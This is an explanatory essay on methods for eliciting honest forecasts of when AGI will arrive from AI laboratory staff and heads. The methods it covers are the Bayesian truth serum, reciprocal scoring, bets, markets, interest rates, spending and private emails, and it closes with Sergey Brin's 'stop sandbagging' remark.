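Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and predict what percentage of the others will choose each answer. As Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain, an answer earns a high score if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted:

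score = log (actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the predictions. (The full method also pays people for predicting well.)

Suppose 100 employees of an AI laboratory say whether they think AGI is more likely than not to arrive before 2031, and guess what percentage of their colleagues will say yes. The 40 who say yes guess 45%, and the 60 who say no guess 20%.

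| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Share predicted by those who say yes | 45% | 55% |
| Share predicted by those who say no | 20% | 80% |
| Average prediction | 27.7% | 68.9% |
| Score (natural logarithm) | +0.37 | −0.14 |

"Yes" wins because it was more common than predicted, even though most people said no.

Employees can expect to score best by answering honestly. Suppose one privately expects AGI before 2031. She treats her own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so she guesses that 45% will answer "yes". She also knows that colleagues who disagree with her will guess lower, which will pull the average prediction below 45%. She therefore expects "yes", her honest answer, to be more common than predicted. A colleague who privately expects AGI later reasons the same way and expects "no" to be more common than predicted. He turns out to be wrong, but he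 had no better answer to give, so his low score doesn't show that he lied.

The argument depends on people taking their own opinions as evidence about everyone else's, which they seem to do. In a well-known experiment that Weaver and Prelec describe, researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be.

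Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized, 24 of which were invented. Some participants heard that the scoring rewarded honesty and that the top third would earn $25, while the others heard that a random third would get the money. The first group claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones. The effect was larger when Weaver and Prelec tempted participants to exaggerate by paying them ten cents for every item they claimed to know.

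Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods of this kind and calls the evidence that they work "sparse and generally weak". His main criticism of tests of the truth serum is that most experimenters don't explain the formula and only tell people that honest answers will earn more. Telling people this makes their answers somewhat more accurate, but it might work just as well without a formula. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments partly avoids this problem, because they explained nothing and showed participants only their scores. Participants still claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on.

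Paying people according to their answers can also make them less truthful. Lehmann describes an experiment on a related method, in which participants earned money when their reports fitted those of others. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and people who received a flat fee were more truthful. The game was unusually easy to manipulate, and telling the truth took no effort, so the result may not apply to difficult forecasts.

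A researcher could apply the truth serum to AGI dates by randomly assigning some laboratory employees to it and asking the rest the same question for a flat fee. If 40% of the first group and 25% of the second said AGI was likely before 2031, employees might have been hiding short timelines, or the truth-serum group might have thought harder because their pay depended on their answers. In the recognition test, participants in the truth-serum group took almost a minute longer over the questions. Weaver and Prelec count an answer as truthful only if it is both honest and carefully considered, so their method can't separate concealment from carelessness.

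It can't help with an individual laboratory head either. The original method needs many respondents, and $25 is unlikely to change what he says about a date that affects investors. The method also makes honesty a respondent's best strategy only if he expects the others to be honest.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and his colleagues proposed a simpler method for questions that nobody can settle soon. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), forecasters split into two groups, and each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

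They tested this on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew its winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure, the group trying to match the superforecasters was about as accurate as the group paid for accuracy, and both did better than the third group. On a broader measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts, the matching group did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

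The result is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the forecast of a panel with an excellent record, not one another's forecasts. They had good reason to treat the panel's forecast as a stand-in for the truth. That reason doesn't apply to AGI, because no panel has a record of predicting it.

If forecasters expect the other group to be biased, reciprocal scoring rewards them for copying the bias. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and she reports a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects the others to say. Suppose she thinks AGI is 5 years away, expects the other group to say 15, and gives the prize four times as much weight as the truth. She reports

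(1 × 5 + 4 × 15) / 5 = 13 years

If everyone privately believes AGI is 5 years away but expects the others to say 15, the two groups can agree closely on a date that nobody believes. Karger and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend using forecasters with records so good that nobody expects them to be biased.

They also admit that the method can reward people for ignoring private information. To counter this, they propose large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should use it. Large teams don't solve the problem for a laboratory's unreleased model, because outsiders can't look it up. Someone who has seen the model and wants to match an outside group's forecast should forecast as though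 he hadn't. The method therefore works worst for the people critics accuse of sandbagging.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, and the 2022 forecasting tournament scored its long-range questions this way. The organizers later gave participants another survey with no reward for accuracy. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the two sets of answers. In the tournament, superforecasters who also took the later survey gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and about 75% by 2100. In the later survey, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070.

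The two questions used different definitions and were answered by different groups, so the difference in dates is not clear evidence that the reward brought out short timelines the superforecasters otherwise kept to themselves. The later survey required AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or an equally profound transformation, while the tournament question required only that one philosopher, Bostrom, be convinced. Of the 78 superforecasters who answered the later question, only about 30 had answered the tournament question.

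Some of the answers were inconsistent. In the unrewarded survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second figure can't be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters had nothing to gain from this inconsistency, so a similar one between a laboratory head's statements to two audiences would not by itself show a motive.

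### Bets and market prices

A bet seems like a good way to test a stated date. If a laboratory head says AGI has even odds of arriving within 8.3 years but privately expects it in five, he should be glad to bet at even money that it will arrive within 8.3 years, since he thinks he has an 80% chance of winning. If he believed his public date, he would see no advantage in either side of the bet.

But money may be worth little to the winner, because AGI could make everyone so rich that a few thousand dollars don't matter, or it could kill everyone. Lehmann gives a business example. A manager asks an employee for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay him for accuracy when the quarter ends. The employee gets nothing if the firm fails, so he earns the most by reporting a chance of zero, whatever he believes.

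If the invented forecaster with the five-year median thinks winnings would be worth only half as much to him after AGI, he shouldn't bet at even money on AGI within five years. He would have a 50% chance of losing his full stake and a 50% chance of winning the equivalent of half of it. He needs a two-thirds chance of winning to break even, so the bet's deadline would have to be about six and a half years away.

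So this man can honestly say "five years" and still refuse every even-money bet on a date earlier than six and a half, which will make him look as if he is hyping AGI. Another man who privately expects AGI in five years but publicly says six and a half will look honest, because he will have no preference between the two sides of a bet on his public date.

One solution is a bet that pays the person who expects AGI soon up front. He gets $10,000 today and pays back, say, $20,000 on an agreed date if AGI hasn't arrived. He can spend the money before AGI arrives, but the other party has to trust him to repay it years later. A laboratory head's shares and job also already depend heavily on AGI, so he could sensibly bet on a late arrival as insurance while expecting an early one. He can also decline to bet if he wants to hide his belief.

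Prediction markets let people trade on AGI without explaining themselves, so employees with inside knowledge might reveal in trades what they wouldn't say. The price would then reflect some of what insiders know, but it wouldn't show which of them knows it. As with a bet, reading the price as a probability can also make a trader seem to expect AGI later than he does, if he thinks money will be worth less after it arrives. For example, if he gives AGI a 50% chance by some date and thinks money will be worth half as much after it, he should pay no more than 33 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives in time.

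Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have proposed looking at interest rates instead. Their argument uses the fact that money may lose its value. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now, and if they expect AI to kill them, they have less reason still. Either way, borrowers must offer more to attract savings, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise. In a simple textbook version,

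real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth + yearly risk of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is about 3%. If people came to expect growth of 20%, it would be about 21%. If they expected ordinary growth and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, it would be about 13%.

When the three first made the argument in 2023, they concluded from low long-term real interest rates that markets did not expect AI of this kind for decades. Those rates are evidence of what investors believed, but if lab heads had successfully hidden early dates, investors wouldn't have known and rates would have been low anyway.

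### What laboratories spend

A laboratory's budget reflects its head's private belief more closely, because he signs it and can lose money if he is wrong. But a budget depends on both how likely each outcome is and how much it is worth. Suppose a data centre will return ten times its cost if AGI arrives within three years and nothing otherwise. It is worth building if the chance of AGI by then is above 10%. The forecaster with a five-year median puts that chance at about 20%, so he builds. A journalist who infers his timeline from the data centre will conclude that the forecaster expects AGI within three years, although he thinks there is about an 80% chance it will take longer.

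A data centre also earns money from ordinary products, so a laboratory that thought AGI was thirty years away might still build one to sell chatbots and programming tools, or because a rival had built one. Low spending is just as hard to interpret, since a laboratory head who expects AGI soon may be unable to raise the money to prepare for it.

Hiring and product plans have similar problems. If a laboratory starts a ten-year research programme, its head may expect AGI to take at least ten years, or he may only be hedging against that possibility. If it stops hiring junior programmers, he may expect AI to do their work soon, but AGI would have to do far more than programming. These plans would be much better evidence of when he expects AGI if he had written down the date he assumed when making them.

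### Private papers

A dated email in which a lab head gives his odds of AGI by a given date would avoid most of these difficulties, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand one over. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he helped to found, has made many of the founders' private emails public. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI released in 2024, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

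The email shows that founders who advertised openness privately expected to reduce it. No survey or market price could have shown that about particular people. But the email contains no date for AGI, and no exhibit seems to have become public that shows a laboratory head privately giving an earlier AGI date than he was giving publicly at the time.

If one did, it would still need careful reading. Companies often set early internal dates to make people hurry. A builder who expects to finish a kitchen in five weeks may promise it to the customer in seven and tell his crew four. Someone who compared the crew's date with the customer's would think he had padded the customer's date by three weeks, when he had padded it by two. Founders also write emails to win over donors and recruits, and an exciting date in such an email may be no more candid than a date in an interview. The private and public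 dates could also refer to different definitions of AGI, as public dates often do.

### What Brin knew

Sergey Brin's joke is a small piece of evidence of this kind, because Brin worked with the Gemini teams and may have heard Hassabis talk about AGI dates in private. If Hassabis had privately told him 2028 and then given a later date in public, "Stop sandbagging" would be a fair description.

But Brin had just said that AGI would arrive before 2030, so he would have found a later date from a colleague with the same information too cautious, even if the colleague sincerely believed it. Suppose there was a 40% chance that Brin would make the joke if Hassabis was deliberately giving a late date, and a 30% chance if he wasn't. A critic who had put the chance of a deliberately late date at 10% should then raise it to about 13%.

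Those two percentages are guesses, and the second could well be larger. If Brin had known that the head of Google's AI laboratory was misleading the public, he probably would not have mentioned it at Google's own developer conference.
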